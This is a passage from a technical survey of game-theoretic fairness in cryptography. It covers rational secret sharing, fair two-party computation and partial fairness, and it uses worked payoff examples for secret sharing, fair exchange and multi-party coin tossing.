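| k < m ≤ n − 2k | 3 | Only that nobody prefers not to learn the secret | 2 |
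| k < m ≤ n − k | 3 to 5 | A limit on the gain from an undetected lie | 2 |
| k < m ≤ n | 3 to 7 | A limit on the gain from learning without the others | Grows with that gain |

With a threshold of 3, the two colluders can neither recover the secret alone nor keep it from the other five. If they stay silent, the other five shares are enough to reconstruct it. If they broadcast false shares, the five true ones still lie on one polynomial of degree 2. No other such polynomial passes through five of the seven points, because it would share at least three points with the true one and so be identical to it. Since nobody can be the only one to learn the secret, the payoff for that outcome does not matter. A threshold that satisfies the first condition exists whenever k is below n/3.

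With a threshold of 5, the other five parties can still reconstruct the secret without the colluders' shares, but they can no longer use this method to tell which shares are false. Instead, they check the shares with authentication tags, which a liar can guess with a small probability. The designer needs to know the payoffs to decide how small that probability must be. With a threshold of 6 or 7, the other parties need the colluders' shares, and the designer has to hide the real round as in the two-party case.

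### Parties with unexpected motives

A designer may also be wrong about what some parties want. Abraham and colleagues point to the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 per cent of users shared no files and the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing brought those hosts no obvious benefit, so they may have done it because they enjoyed it.

They therefore define a protocol as t-immune if up to t parties can behave in any way without lowering the others' payoffs. Immunity, like complete fairness, protects the parties who follow the protocol, while resilience limits what deviators can gain. In a (k, t)-robust protocol, a coalition of up to k parties cannot gain by deviating, whatever t other parties do. This requires stricter conditions, because the unpredictable parties may give their shares to the coalition or broadcast false ones. A protocol that does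 not depend on known payoffs needs a threshold above k + t and at most n − 2k − 2t. Seven parties with a threshold of 3 can thus tolerate one self-interested deviator and one unpredictable party, instead of two colluders.

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, assume that no party is honest. Some are rational, and an adversary who may do anything controls the rest. Their protocol computes a joint result in rounds, each of which is a test with probability ½.

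Suppose nine parties share a secret with a threshold of five, and three of the parties are malicious. If Alice withholds her share, the other five rational parties still broadcast enough shares to reconstruct the secret. In a real round everyone then learns the result, and in a test round her silence makes everyone quit. She expects ½ × 3 = 1.5 from withholding and 3 from following the protocol, and her payoff for learning the result alone doesn't affect this comparison.

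With a fourth malicious party, this protection fails. The adversary could give its four shares to one rational party, who would then have five and could leave, while the other four would be one share short. The protocol therefore tolerates at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 2 malicious parties. Even within that limit, the adversary can make every rational party quit without a result, but it cannot choose who learns the result. The rational parties are thus protected from unfairness but not guaranteed a result.

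Asharov and Lindell's protocol for three or more parties removes the temptation by letting some parties learn the secret early. Suppose five parties hold shares of a secret s with a threshold of three. The dealer has also shared a random mask r with threshold three and the masked secret s ⊕ r with threshold two. All five first reveal r, then publish their shares of s one at a time. After Alice and Bob have published theirs, the other three can compute the secret and may stop. Alice and Bob then recover s ⊕ r between themselves, using rounds that are real with probability ½, and remove the mask.

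This version assumes that once another party knows the secret, Alice does not care how many more learn it. Her highest possible payoff is then U, and cheating gives her at most an even chance of getting it, so β = ½ works for any payoffs. The full version of the paper also has a protocol for three or more parties that works for all polynomial payoffs, takes a constant number of rounds on average and has the best possible resistance to coalitions.

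### A small number of honest parties

Ong, Parkes and colleagues (2008), in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, add honest parties instead of malicious ones. Most parties are rational, but a few follow the protocol even against their own interest, perhaps out of altruism or laziness. Nobody knows who they are. The protocol does not need simultaneous messages and takes two rounds:

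1. The first m − 1 parties broadcast their shares.
2. If all of them have done so, the remaining parties broadcast theirs. Otherwise the remaining parties stay silent.

A rational party in the second round already has enough shares to recover the secret, so it may stay silent. An honest party in that round broadcasts its share, which is the only one the first group still needs. A rational party in the first group therefore broadcasts, since its silence would stop the protocol. It cannot gain by waiting to see the rest of its group's shares, because those shares and its own are still one short of the number needed to recover the secret.

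Suppose there are 100 parties, the threshold is 60, and each party is honest with probability 0.1. The chance that none of the last 41 is honest is 0.9⁴¹, or about 1.3 per cent. A rational party in the first group then has an expected payoff of about 2.96 from broadcasting and 0 from staying silent. More generally, everyone learns the secret with all but negligible probability if the number of honest parties grows faster than the logarithm of n and the second group is a constant fraction of the n parties.

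Cleve's theorem for larger groups does not rule this out, because its proof treats the faulty members as one party with one aim, whereas here each rational party acts in its own interest. Ong and colleagues also obtain an exact equilibrium, unlike Kol and Naor's protocol for messages sent one at a time, in which a party may gain a tiny amount by deviating. Ong and colleagues worry that if some parties pursue such gains, others will find larger ones. Their own protocol instead has a small chance that the honest parties fail to recover the secret.

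The designer no longer needs to know what the secret is worth to someone who learns it alone, but does need a reasonable estimate of how many parties are honest. If only 1 per cent are, the second group contains no honest party about 66 per cent of the time, and a rational party in the first group has an expected payoff of only about 1.01 from broadcasting. This is still better than staying silent, so it broadcasts. In about two runs out of three, the second group then learns the secret and the first does not. If being left out has a payoff of −2 instead of 0, the expected payoff from broadcasting falls to about −0.31, and nobody in the first group broadcasts.

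## 2008–2012: When never aborting is an equilibrium

In secret sharing, a dealer prepares what the parties exchange. In the more general problem of two-party computation, Alice and Bob each bring an input and want to learn a function of both inputs. Exchange is the special case where each party's output is the other's input. Between 2008 and 2012, cryptographers found functions that two parties can compute fairly against any adversary. They also worked out for which payoffs a protocol can give both parties a reason never to abort. Most of these protocols, like those for rational secret sharing, hide the round in which the results become real.

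### Complete fairness for some functions

In 2008, Gordon and colleagues showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness. For two decades, most researchers had taken Cleve's theorem to mean this was impossible. One of their examples is the millionaires' problem, in which Alice and Bob want to know whether Alice is richer without revealing how much either has.

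Suppose Alice and Bob each have a whole number of millions between 1 and 10. They start with a joint computation that is secure with abort and gives them shares of two lists of ten entries. If Alice has 4 million and Bob has 6 million, the answer is in the fourth entry of her list and the sixth entry of his, and all other entries are blank. In each of ten rounds, Bob sends the share that opens Alice's next entry, and then Alice sends the share that opens his. Authentication tags reveal any altered share. If Alice quits in round k and Bob has no answer yet, he assumes that she has k million and works out the answer himself.

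Alice learns in round 4 that she is not richer, two rounds before Bob would. If she quits then, he assumes she has 4 million, and if she waits until round 5, he assumes 5 million. He reaches the right answer in both cases. If she quits in round 2, he assumes 2 million, but she has learned nothing, and she could have had the same effect in the ideal world by telling the third party that she had 2 million. If Bob had only 3 million, he would have learned in round 3 that she was richer, before she did.

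This method works for every function with a limited number of possible inputs and no embedded XOR. A function has an embedded XOR if Alice and Bob each have two inputs for which the results follow the pattern of XOR. When each party has two possible inputs, the method covers AND and OR. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

An embedded XOR does not always rule out complete fairness. Gordon and colleagues gave a protocol for the following function, whose top two rows are XOR:

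| | Bob enters y₁ | Bob enters y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enters x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Alice enters x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Alice enters x₃ | 1 | 1 |

Here the real round is random, and each round is the real one with probability 1/5 if no earlier round was. Before the real round, each party sees the result for their own input and a random input for the other. From the real round on, both see the true result. Alice sees her value first in every round, and if she quits, Bob outputs the last value he saw. If he has seen none, he computes the result from his own input and a random input for her.

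Suppose the inputs are x₁ and y₁, so the true result is 0, and Alice quits in the first round if she sees a 0, which happens with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5. Bob then has to pick a random row of the y₁ column, and he outputs 0 with probability 1/3. So Alice quits and Bob outputs 0 with probability 1/5, and she quits and he outputs 1 with probability 2/5.

Complete fairness requires that an adversary in the ideal world can produce the same figures. With probability 1/5, it enters x₁ and learns the true result, and Bob also gets 0. Otherwise it shows Alice a random bit. If the bit is 0, which happens with probability 2/5 overall, it enters x₂ a third of the time and x₃ the rest of the time, and Bob gets 1 in either case. If the bit is 1, Alice does not quit, and the adversary later enters x₁ as usual. This produces matching figures, and the same rule also works if Bob holds y₂, as it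 must, because the adversary does not know his input. Alice therefore achieves nothing by quitting that she could not have achieved by choosing her input.

Gordon and colleagues also proved that complete fairness for a function with an embedded XOR requires the number of rounds to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter. *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Asharov, 2014) extended the positive results to functions with more than two possible outputs. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) considered functions that give each party a different bit, and left some of them unclassified. None of this helps with contract signing, because a completely fair exchange would still give the parties a fair coin.

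### Partial fairness

For functions such as XOR, some relaxation of fairness is unavoidable. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) keeps the ideal world unchanged and relaxes how closely a protocol must match it. A protocol is 1/p-secure if, for every adversary attacking it, there is an ideal-world adversary such that efficient tests distinguish the real outcome from the ideal one with an advantage of at most 1/p, plus a negligible amount.

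Their protocol resembles the one above, except that the real round is equally likely to be any of r rounds. As in the coin flip by Moran and colleagues, Alice can cheat Bob only by quitting in exactly that round. The round is harder to identify when fake values often equal the true result. Gordon and Katz prove that if a fake value equals the true result with probability at least α, Alice quits in the real round with probability at most 1/(αr), even if she knows the true result in advance.

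The proof is by induction. The bound is trivial for one round. Suppose it holds for r rounds, and consider a protocol with r + 1. Let s be the probability that a real value would make Alice quit in the opening round. A fake value then makes her quit there with probability at least αs. She succeeds at once if the opening round is real and she quits, which has probability s/(r + 1). To succeed later, she needs the real round to be a later one, must not quit on the fake value, and must then find the real round among the remaining r. Her total chance is at most

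s/(r + 1) + r/(r + 1) × (1 − αs) × 1/(αr) = 1/(α(r + 1)).

The terms containing s cancel, so the bound holds whatever rule she uses for quitting.

For the XOR of two bits, a fake result is right half the time, so 200 rounds reduce her chance to 1 per cent. In general, if Bob has N possible inputs, a random one is his actual input with probability 1/N, and pN rounds are enough. If both parties have too many possible inputs but there are few possible results, the protocol can sometimes show a completely random result. It then needs about p² rounds for each possible result.

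Gordon and Katz also prove that some functions with too many inputs and too many results have no 1/p-secure protocol for any p above 2. Their positive theorem does not cover a swap of digital signatures, because there are too many possible signatures. Alice could also check each value as it arrived, so she would know which round gave her the real signature.

The comparison with an ideal world exposed a weakness in some earlier methods, which hide the result behind random noise that shrinks as the protocol proceeds. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 1 to 1,000 and want to know whether the numbers are equal. In the ideal world, Alice can make Bob believe they are equal with probability only 1/1,000. With the noise method, the answer starts out as an almost random bit, so she can make him believe this with probability about ½ by quitting in the first round.

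Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2015), in *Toward a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, object that the definition of 1/p-security allows a total break of security with probability 1/p, so inputs could leak as well. Gordon and Katz's protocols keep the inputs private in every run, but the definition does not require this.

The definition of partial fairness doesn't use payoffs, but a party who knows them can calculate how much the remaining imperfection could change its expected payoff. With the payoffs in the first table of the contract example, which range from −2 to 5, Alice's expected payoff differs from its ideal-world value by at most 7/p, or 0.07 for p = 100. This difference is small but not negligible, so a 1/p-secure protocol need not be an equilibrium. Conversely, a protocol can be an equilibrium and still let a party who ignores its own payoff cheat often. Groce and Katz therefore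 call the two notions incomparable.

### The fail-stop game

In 2011 Asharov and colleagues defined a game in which each party chooses only whether to continue or abort, and asked which cryptographic guarantee corresponds to an equilibrium of that game. An abort is public and ends the game. Each party then writes down a guess at its output. The honest party follows the protocol's rule for guessing, while the deviating party may guess however it likes. Neither party can retaliate after an abort, so no equilibrium of this game depends on an empty threat.

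Both parties know two possible inputs for Alice and two for Bob, and chance picks one of each. The inputs are such that each party's correct output depends on which of the two the other party holds. Before any message is sent, each party can therefore do no better than guess, and is right with probability ½. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob's output is right | Bob's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's output is right | 0 | 1 |
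| Alice's output is wrong | −1 | 0 |

When Alice may deviate, the definition fixes Bob's payoff at 0 so that he has no reason to deviate. The test is then repeated with the roles swapped. A protocol is fair in this sense if "never abort" is a computational Nash equilibrium in both cases for every suitable choice of the four inputs.

The matching cryptographic game replaces the self-interested player with an adversary that may have any aim but can deviate only by aborting and choosing its guess. It scores 1 if only its own output is right, −1 if only the honest party's output is right, and 0 otherwise. The protocol is fair if no efficient adversary has an expected score more than negligibly above 0.

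Asharov and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for correct protocols. If both parties continue to the end, both are almost certainly right, and each gets 0. If some adversary has an expected score of 0.1, Alice can run it privately, abort when it aborts and copy its guess. This gives her 0.1, so "never abort" is not an equilibrium. Conversely, any strategy that gives her more than 0 is itself an adversary with a positive score. The adversary's motives don't matter because its score is calculated in the same way as her payoff.

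The journal version adds a description of what such a protocol looks like from round to round. If Alice aborts, her expected payoff is the probability that only she is right minus the probability that only Bob is. Adding the probability that both are right to each term gives

Pr[Alice is right] − Pr[Bob is right].

Alice therefore gains by aborting exactly when she is more likely to be right than Bob at that moment. A protocol is fair if and only if neither party's chance of being right ever exceeds the other's by more than a negligible amount, a property called limited gradual release. In the gradual-release protocols of the 1980s, one party always has a small but not negligible advantage.

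Asharov and colleagues describe secrecy and correctness in the same way. For secrecy, a party loses 1 if the other can tell which of two inputs it used, when both inputs lead to the same output. "Never abort" is then an equilibrium exactly when the protocol keeps the inputs private. The loss falls on the owner of the secret because rewarding the other party for discovering it would give the owner no reason to protect it.

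### Weaker than complete fairness, but still out of reach

This notion is weaker than complete fairness because it concerns averages. Suppose a protocol secretly tosses a coin to decide which party gets the true result and which gets a false one, and tells neither party which they received. In half the runs, a malicious Alice has the correct result and Bob does not, which complete fairness forbids. But each party is right half the time, so neither has an advantage on average, and "never abort" is an equilibrium. Asharov and colleagues accept advantages in individual runs as long as they balance out over many runs.

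The notion is also weaker because it covers only fail-stop parties and random inputs from two known pairs. A party who knows more about the other's input starts with an advantage, which may make an otherwise fair protocol unfair.

Even so, no protocol can meet the definition if it makes both parties right with probability noticeably above ½. Each party starts with a ½ chance of guessing its output. If Alice's chance can exceed Bob's by at most a negligible amount μ, and his next chance can exceed hers by at most μ, then neither can rise by more than 2μ per round. After i rounds, each is at most

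½ + 2iμ.

With μ at 2⁻¹²⁸, a billion rounds would add only about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. A protocol that ends with both parties right must raise each party's chance of being right from ½ to 1. Whoever receives a message that produces a noticeable part of that rise has a lead and gains by aborting.

Below this limit, fairness is possible. For any probability from 0 to ½, Asharov and colleagues construct a fair protocol in which both parties are right with that probability. At ½, a joint computation gives both parties their true results or gives both false ones, with equal probability. If Alice sees her value first and aborts, Bob picks one of his two possible outputs at random. Each of them is then right half the time, so Alice gains nothing by aborting. At probability 0, exactly one party is right in every run, as in the example with the secret coin.

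These protocols work only if the parties cannot check their results until the exchange is over. Asharov and colleagues suggest using them in a repeated contest where two parties jointly compute a key and whoever presents the correct one wins a prize. The protocols do not suit contract signing, because Alice can check a signature immediately and few people would want a contract that fails half the time.

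### A reason to compute the function

Groce and Katz traced the impossibility to the payoffs. With a trusted third party, both parties are right and each gets 0. If they ignore the third party and guess, each is right half the time, independently of the other, and each expects

¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = 0.

The parties have no reason to compute the function even in the ideal world, so they will not run a protocol if doing so uses any resources.

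In the journal version, Asharov and colleagues reply that the two works complement each other, and that a fixed payoff for taking part would give the parties a reason to start. But if a party keeps this payoff after an abort, it adds the same amount to continuing and to aborting, so the impossibility remains. Groce and Katz instead attach a value to both parties being right.

Each party's payoff is a if both parties are right, b if only it is right, c if only the other is right, and d if neither is, where b > a ≥ d ≥ c. In the ideal world, a party that gets the abort symbol back from the third party chooses its output by a fallback rule, which may depend on its input or may simply be a random guess. The parties have a strict incentive to compute the function if, for some pair of fallback rules, sending the input is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each party's payoff falls if it alone does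 anything else, whatever its input.

Groce and Katz proved that whenever this holds, the parties can compute the function without a third party by a protocol that is a computational Nash equilibrium for the same payoffs and inputs. The function can be any function with a fixed, finite set of inputs, and XOR is not an exception. The protocol works as follows:

1. A joint computation picks a hidden real round. Each round is the real one with probability p if no earlier round was.
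2. It prepares a value for each party in every round. Before the real round, each party's value comes from its own fallback rule. From the real round on, the values are the true results. The parties receive only shares of these values.
3. In each of n rounds, Bob sends the share that opens Alice's value, and then Alice sends the share that opens his.
4. If one party quits, the other outputs the last value it opened. If it has opened none, it uses its fallback rule.

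The earlier protocols for complete and partial fairness made their fake values from random inputs. Here the fake values come from the fallback rules, so if Alice quits before the real round, Bob's output has the same distribution as if she had sent the abort symbol to a third party. She knows this would give her less than a.

### Why nobody gains by quitting

Bob cannot gain by quitting, because Alice opens her value first. If he quits in the real round or later, she already has the true result. If he quits earlier, his outcome is as bad as if he had aborted in the ideal world.

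Alice can gain only by quitting in the real round itself. Let u be the most she can expect from aborting in the ideal world, which is less than a. Suppose that the real round has not yet passed and she has just opened some value. If α is now the probability that the current round is the real one, quitting gives her at most

αb + (1 − α)u,

which is less than a as long as α is below (a − u)/(b − u).

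The designer controls α through p. The value Alice sees may make the real round more likely, because her fallback rule may rarely produce that value. Let q be the smallest probability with which the rule produces any particular value. By Bayes' rule, α is at most p/q, so quitting does not pay if

p < q × (a − u)/(b − u).

This requires q to be above 0. If the fallback rule never produced some value, Alice would know the round was real when she saw that value. Groce and Katz show that the designer can always adjust the rules to give every value a small chance without destroying the strict incentive.

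The real round falls outside the n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is negligible because p does not depend on the security parameter. For p = 0.2 and n = 128, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Alice would gain by quitting in the last round if the real round had not come before, but this happens too rarely to affect a computational equilibrium.

The theorem also covers parties who may deviate from the protocol in any way. In that case, the protocol adds authentication tags to the shares, and in the ideal world each party must also strictly prefer entering its true input to entering a false one.

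### The XOR example

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and want the XOR of the two. Being right together is worth ½ to each, being the only one who is right is worth 1, being the only one who is wrong is worth −1, and both being wrong is worth 0. The fallback rule is to guess at random. In the ideal world, sending the input gives Alice ½, while aborting gives her

¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = 0.125.

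The incentive is strict. Here u is 0.125 and q is ½, so the general bound allows any p below 3/14, or about 0.214.

Take p = 0.2, and suppose Alice opens her value in round one and quits. The value is real with probability 0.2 and otherwise a random bit, so she is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Bob has to guess and is right with probability 0.5. Her expected payoff is

0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.25,

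half of what she gets by finishing. Waiting does not help her, because in every later round that might be the real one, she faces the same odds.

The two results do not conflict because they use different payoffs. In the same example, Alice's lead over Bob when she quits is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. With the payoffs of Asharov and colleagues, that lead is her whole payoff, and it beats the 0 she gets by continuing. Groce and Katz's payoffs add ½ whenever both are right. Continuing always earns this bonus, so it gives her 0.5, while quitting earns it only 30 per cent of the time and gives her 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. Even with a bonus of only 0.01, the protocol would still be an equilibrium for p just under 0.015, and the real round would arrive after about 67 rounds on average. No protocol works if the bonus is exactly 0.

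The protocol does not protect Bob from an Alice who ignores her own payoff. If she quits in round one, she loses 0.25, but his expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05. In the ideal world, she could reduce it only to 0.125.

It also depends on the designer's estimate of what a lone result is worth. Suppose being the only one who is right is actually worth 2 to Alice. With p still at 0.2, quitting in round one gives her

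0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.55,

so she quits. Yet the parties still have a strict incentive to use a third party, since aborting in the ideal world would give her only 0.375. The theorem therefore still promises a fair protocol, but with a smaller p. If b is the value of being right alone, an exact calculation for this example gives the condition p < (2.5 − b)/(b + 1.5).

| Value of being right alone | Payoff from aborting in the ideal world | p must be below | Average wait for the real round at that limit |
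|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 1.7 rounds |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1/7 | 7 rounds |
| 2.4 | 0.475 | 1/39 | 39 rounds |
| 2.5 or more | 0.5 or more | No p works | – |

The designer can allow for uncertainty about the payoffs by choosing a small p, as in rational secret sharing, but this fails if Alice values being right alone too highly. If it is worth 2.5 to her, she is indifferent between using a third party and guessing, and if it is worth more, she prefers to guess. The other payoffs also affect whether a party quits. If being right alone were worth 1.5, a party that valued the finished result at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would quit at p = 0.2, because quitting would give it 0.31.

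### A completely fair protocol that is not an equilibrium

The AND function illustrates Groce and Katz's warning that a completely fair protocol need not be an equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues' protocol computes AND with complete fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob hold random bits and have the payoffs from the XOR example, where a party who is the only one to be right gets a payoff of 1.

If Alice's bit is 0, she knows before the protocol starts that the result is 0. She gets ½ by following the protocol. If she instead enters 1 and runs the protocol to the end, both parties receive Bob's bit. When that bit is 0, both are right and she gets ½. When it is 1, Bob wrongly concludes that the result is 1, while Alice ignores the output, answers 0 and gets 1. Her expected payoff from entering 1 is ¾, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium.

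The protocol is still completely fair, because Alice could have told a trusted third party the same lie and misled Bob in the same way. Even if she could only abort and not lie, she would have no strict incentive to finish the protocol, because aborting would leave her with the right answer and a payoff of at least ½, whatever Bob's fallback rule.

Groce and Katz prove a sufficient condition for a fair protocol but did not establish whether it is necessary. They conjecture that when parties may do anything, an equilibrium protocol exists only if either the parties have a strict incentive in the ideal world or two parties can compute the function with complete fairness.

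## 2013–2022: Measuring the cheater's gain and the honest party's loss

Groce and Katz's theorem does not help when the parties care too much about being the only one with the right answer. The designer may then have to choose among protocols that all give someone a reason to cheat. In 2013, *Rational Protocol Design*, by Garay, Katz and colleagues, proposed a way to compare such protocols.

### A designer against an attacker

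Their game has two players, a designer and an attacker. The designer chooses a protocol, then the attacker studies it and chooses an attack, which may include taking control of Alice or Bob. A party the attacker does not control follows the protocol and has no payoff. The designer's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, so the best protocol is the one whose most profitable attack earns the least.

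Researchers studying rational secret sharing instead give every party a payoff and ask whether any would leave. This model suits strangers who trade with each other. Garay and colleagues had in mind parties, such as the branches of a bank, who trust one another and fear an outsider, although the attacker can also represent participants who cheat together.

The change makes equilibria easy to define, because the game ends after two moves. A protocol is optimal exactly when choosing it is an equilibrium strategy for the designer, up to negligible gains. The change also lets designers work in stages, as they often do when they assume a perfect broadcast channel and later replace it with a cryptographic protocol. In earlier models of rational parties, this replacement could destroy the equilibrium, but Garay and colleagues proved that in their game it does not noticeably raise the attacker's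 payoff.

### A price for each breach

Garay and colleagues calculate what an attack earns using an ideal world with a flawed third party, which accepts commands that break security. One command reveals the result to the attacker without committing the attacker to the input it used. Another replaces the honest party's result with a false one. Each command has an assigned value, which the attacker earns by using it. The payoff of a real attack is the smallest total value an ideal-world attacker must earn to reproduce its effects, or infinity if no ideal-world attacker can reproduce them.

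Suppose that revealing the result pays 10, falsifying it pays 6, and taking control of a party costs 2. Alice and Bob use the following protocol:

1. A joint computation that is secure with abort splits the result into two shares and picks at random who will see the result first. If the computation breaks off, the honest party assumes a default input for the other and works out the result alone.
2. The party picked receives the missing share, and then the other party does.

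An attacker who controls Bob has an even chance of seeing the result first. If it does, it can stop and leave Alice with a result based on a default input. An ideal-world adversary can reproduce this in two ways. It can look at the result, for a payoff of 10, and then enter the default input for Bob, or it can enter his real input and falsify Alice's result, for a payoff of 6. Only the smaller payoff counts. If Alice sees the result first, the attacker has nothing to gain. Its expected payoff is therefore ½ × 6 − 2 = 1.

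If Bob always saw the result first, the attacker would get 6 − 2 = 4. Garay and colleagues proved that for some functions no protocol can do better than the random order. If controlling a party cost more than 3, the attacker would lose money on this attack and would not attempt it.

In larger groups, the cost of controlling parties can make up for the lack of an honest majority. Suppose there are 11 parties, each costs 2 to control, and learning their secrets is worth 9. The designer can use a protocol that is fully secure while most parties are honest and keeps the results correct even when most are not. To learn anything it should not, the attacker must control six parties, which costs 12, more than the secrets are worth. This result assumes that the attacker chooses which parties to control before the protocol starts.

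### Ranking protocols by the best attack

*How Fair is Your Protocol?* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to fairness. The attacker's payoff depends on who gets the result. In the symbols below, the first digit is 1 if the attacker gets it, and the second is 1 if the honest party does. The numbers come from the contract between Alice and Bob.

| Who gets the result | Attacker's payoff | In the contract example |
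|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker | γ₁₀ | 5 |
| Both | γ₁₁ | 3 |
| Neither | γ₀₀ | 0 |
| Only the honest party | γ₀₁ | −2 |

One protocol is at least as fair as another if the best attack on the first yields no higher payoff than the best attack on the second, up to a negligible amount. With a trusted third party, the attacker's best payoff is 3. In the plain swap, the attacker gets 5 by controlling Bob, who receives first.

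The random-order protocol falls between them. Whichever party the attacker controls, that party receives first with probability ½, and the attacker then stops and gets γ₁₀. Otherwise, the honest party already has its signature when the attacker's turn comes, and the attacker finishes and gets γ₁₁. Quitting before then would give it only γ₀₀. The value of the best attack is the average

(γ₁₀ + γ₁₁)/2 = (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

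No two-party protocol for swapping signatures can have a lower value. The attacker can toss a coin to decide whether to control Alice or Bob, follow the protocol, and stop as soon as it can produce the other party's signature. As in the arguments of the 1980s, one party always reaches that point first. With probability ½ the attacker controls that party and gets γ₁₀. Otherwise, the honest party can already produce the attacker's signature, and the attacker gets γ₁₁. The attacker's average payoff is therefore (γ₁₀ + γ₁₁)/2, the same as before.

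This argument uses only the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact values. The random order is therefore the best choice for signatures as long as the attacker most prefers to be the only one who gets the result and does not prefer a failed exchange to a completed one.

A protocol can rank best without being game-theoretically fair. Under the random order, Bob gets 4 by cheating and 3 by following the protocol, so he will cheat if he cares only about his payoff. Alice then expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5. That is better than the −2 she would get by going first in a plain swap, but the ranking does not depend on her payoff.

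### Comparison with partial fairness

Partial fairness also ranks protocols by the size of p. The random order is 1/2-secure because half of its runs are perfectly fair. Other protocols do better for some functions. With 200 rounds, Gordon and Katz's protocol for XOR limits the chance of successful cheating to 1 per cent. Under the payoffs in the table, the best attack on this protocol would earn at most about 3 + 0.01 × (5 − 3) = 3.02.

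Garay and colleagues proved that for a special class of payoffs, their notion implies 1/p-security but 1/p-security does not imply theirs. For example, if the attacker gets 1 for being the only party to learn the result and 0 otherwise, its expected payoff is the probability of an unfair run. If that probability is at most 1/p, no test can distinguish the protocol from the ideal world with an advantage greater than 1/p. The converse fails because 1/p-security tolerates occasional leaks of an input. In Garay and colleagues' notion, such an attack has an infinite payoff because the flawed third party can be unfair but cannot reveal inputs, so it cannot reproduce the leak. While comparing the two notions, Garay and colleagues also found and corrected a shortcoming in the definition of 1/p-security.

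The ranking becomes more sensitive to the payoffs when a computation has several stages, as in a multi-stage auction. *Fair Distributed Computation of Reactive Functions* (Garay, Tackmann and Zikas, 2015) shows that revealing a result over more rounds can then reduce what the attacker earns. The number of rounds needed depends on the exact payoffs.

### A coin toss that the quitter loses

In coin tossing, a forfeit is a simpler way to limit a cheater's gain. In the earlier version of Blum's coin flip, Alice could gain by quitting because Bob then tossed a coin of his own. Suppose instead that anyone who quits or opens a commitment incorrectly forfeits, and that Alice has bet on 0 and Bob on 1, with the winner getting 1 and the loser 0. Alice still sees the result before Bob does, but if it is 1, she loses whether or not she quits. Neither player can raise their chance of winning above ½,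 so honest play is an equilibrium.

Alice can still influence the result. If she quits whenever she is about to win, the coin will always come up 1. Cleve's theorem rules out a coin that neither party can influence, but this protocol only has to prevent either party from biasing the coin in its own favour. Bob is safe even if Alice does not care about her bet, because any bias she causes helps him. When the two bets are opposed, limiting her gain also limits his loss.

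### Cheaters who gain and cheaters who do harm

With more than two parties, the limits on gain and loss separate. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, let each party bet publicly on 0 or 1. A party gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs. They defined two notions of fairness:

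- **CSP fairness** (cooperative strategy proofness). No coalition up to a stated size can raise its expected joint payoff by more than a negligible amount if the others are honest.
- **Maximin fairness.** No coalition up to a stated size can reduce an honest party's expected payoff by more than a negligible amount below its honest level, which here is ½.

Two of their protocols illustrate the difference. Suppose Alice bets on 0, and Bob, Carol and Dave bet on 1. In the announcement protocol, Alice tosses a coin and broadcasts the result. If she stays silent, the result is 1. In the commitment protocol, all four commit to random bits. Alice opens hers, and then the others open theirs. If Bob, Carol or Dave fails to open, the result is 0. Otherwise, it is the XOR of the opened bits.

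| | Announcement protocol | Commitment protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Alice colludes with Bob and Carol, and stays silent if her coin shows 0 | Bob refuses to open his commitment |
| Result | Always 1 | Always 0 |
| Cheaters' joint payoff | 2 instead of 1.5 | 0 instead of 0.5 |
| Honest parties | Dave gets 1 instead of 0.5 | Carol and Dave get 0 instead of 0.5; Alice gets 1 |
| Fairness violated | CSP fairness | Maximin fairness |

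The announcement protocol is maximin-fair against fail-stop parties, because Alice can only turn a 0 into a 1, which helps every honest party. But a malicious Alice could announce 0 without tossing a coin. Chung and colleagues proved that with three or more parties and only one of them betting on 0, no protocol is maximin-fair against malicious coalitions of all but one party. The usual methods for making a fail-stop protocol withstand malicious parties do not preserve maximin fairness.

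The commitment protocol is CSP-fair even against malicious coalitions of up to three. Alice has to decide whether to open her bit before she sees the others' bits, so she can't base her decision on them. Bob, Carol and Dave can force a 0, but the only coalition that prefers 0 is Alice by herself. If she colludes with Bob, their joint payoff is 1 whatever the result, so they can cheat Carol and Dave without lowering their own payoff or violating CSP fairness.

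Chung and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, based on the strong Nash equilibrium, that no coalition can benefit all its members by deviating. A duel in which one party from each side plays Blum's toss on behalf of everyone meets this requirement for any set of bets. The requirement is enough if coalition members cannot share their winnings. If they can, a party may agree to lose on purpose in return for a payment, and only CSP fairness rules that out.

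According to Wu, Asharov and Shi's *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, CSP fairness fits the rational protocol design framework if the attacker's payoff is its coalition's winnings instead of a value assigned to each breach.

### How large a coalition each notion allows

If at least two parties bet on each side, neither notion is achievable against coalitions of all but one party. Wu and colleagues examined smaller coalitions. Suppose Alice and Erin bet on 0, Bob and Carol bet on 1, and Alice and Bob fight a duel for the group. No coalition of two can gain:

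- If the two members bet on opposite sides, their joint payoff is always 1.
- If they bet on the same side, one of them is in the duel and can only lose by cheating.

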